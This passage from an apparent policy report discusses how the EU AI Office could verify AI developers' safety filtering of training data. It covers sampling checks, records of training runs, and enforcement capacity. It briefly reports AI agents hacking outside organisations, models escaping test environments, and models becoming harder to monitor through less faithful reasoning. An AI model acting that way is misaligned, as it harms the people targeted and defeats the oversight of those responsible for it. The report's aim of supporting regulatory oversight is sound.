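The AI Office may have several questions about a filter, and they require different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the company specify a filter?** | Framework, Model Report, filtering program | The company may not have followed the specification |
| **Does the model lack the knowledge?** | Tests with refusals removed | The testers may have failed to draw the knowledge out |
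| **Is the knowledge hard to restore?** | Retraining on hazardous text | An attacker may have better text |
| **Did the filter cause the gap?** | A similar model trained on unfiltered data | Usually nobody has trained one |
| **Did the company apply the filter to all the data?** | Training data and records of the run | The company may not have kept them, or may show inspectors a different collection |

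A specification is not enough, as a recent case involving another kind of filter shows. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block answers about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report in August 2026.

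An official who had read only the description of the classifiers would have had no reason to suspect the gap. Something similar could happen with training data if, for instance, engineers added a late batch of scientific papers from a new supplier without filtering it. The company might then, in good faith, give the AI Office an inaccurate description of its filtering.

Tests on the finished model might also miss that mistake. If the model scored poorly on virology, the AI Office would know only that it was weak on the questions asked, and the late batch might concern a pathogen the test did not cover. Conversely, a model might do well on virology even though the company applied its filter exactly as described, because the classifier was poor or the model had worked out the answers from harmless biology.

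#### Checking a sample of the data

Inspectors could check whether a company had applied its filter without reading the whole collection. Company B in the earlier example removed 30 million of its 10 billion documents because a classifier had scored them above 0.8. Inspectors could draw 3,000 documents at random from the data actually used to train the model and run the same classifier on them.

If Company B applied the filter to everything, none of the 3,000 items in the sample should score above 0.8. If it never applied the filter, about nine should, since 0.3% of the original collection did. The chance of finding none would then be about one in 8,000, so even this small sample can reliably distinguish a filter that the company used from one it never used.

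Partial failures are harder to detect. If a tenth of the collection bypassed the filter, and that tenth contained the usual share of hazardous documents, a sample of 3,000 documents would contain an average of 0.9 hazardous ones. Inspectors would find none about 41% of the time. With a sample of 10,000, they would miss the problem only about 5% of the time. A classifier can score that many documents with little compute, so sample size should not be the main obstacle.

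It would be harder to establish that the sample came from the right collection. A company could, deliberately or by accident, give inspectors a clean copy that differed from the data used to train the model. Records made during the training run would help, especially if they included a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their mitigations, but it does not expressly require them to keep fingerprints, the training data or the documents they removed. If the AI Office wants this evidence for future models, it should ask companies before training starts to preserve it.

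A successful check would show only that the company had applied its filter as specified. To judge whether the classifier flagged the right documents, a subject expert would have to read some of them, including some that scored just below the threshold.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office's requests of 24 August 2026 were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In his view, the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have prepared, including by drafting their documentation and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

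Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from some of the developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

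She did not name the companies, but said that some providers had not received this request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. A company may therefore have received no request only because the AI Office already had its answers.

Filtering was not among the topics she described. The question about external evaluators is indirectly relevant because an evaluator who can retrain a model can test its filter much better than one who can only send it questions. The AI Office could also have asked about filtering in its extra questions on Article 55.

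The Commission has also sent questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to dozens of companies. The best-documented questions about training data so far concern whether companies were allowed to use it rather than whether it was safe.

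Since then, the Commission has turned to the summer's security incidents. The Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from a test environment. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

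The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question comes closest to the Code's example of filtering, which concerns unfaithful chain-of-thought traces. If the models are harder to monitor partly because their reasoning has become less faithful, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what examples of reasoning the companies trained them on.

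The AI Office does not appear to have published any statement or finding on whether a company's safety filtering is adequate. This is unsurprising, because enforcement began four months ago and the Office has several serious incidents to investigate. Without such a statement, companies have no official example of a good answer about filtering.

### Can the AI Office do the work?

The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size can easily read a company's description of its filter. Retraining a very large model on hazardous text takes specialised staff, secure facilities and a great deal of computing power, though the Commission could reduce the computing power it has to supply by demanding access to the provider's infrastructure. Auditing the training data would need people who understand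 both data processing and the hazardous subject.

The Commission can hire some of this expertise. The implementing regulation lets it appoint independent experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments for a subject as narrow as biological-weapons filtering, because many of the people who know it best may have recently worked for AI companies. The experts must also have adequate security, which is very important if they will handle documents that a company removed from its training data.

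Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computing power and evaluation results. The same argument would apply to training data, which may need verification more, since outsiders who have the model can repeat an evaluation but can't reconstruct the training data.

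With so few staff, the AI Office will have to choose which models to check. It would make sense to start with open-weight models whose developers rely on filtering to make a biological risk acceptable.

The Office may also learn about failures from people inside the companies. According to Mätzler, it has launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer who knows that a batch of data bypassed the filter could point inspectors to the right files, which would be much quicker than searching billions of documents.
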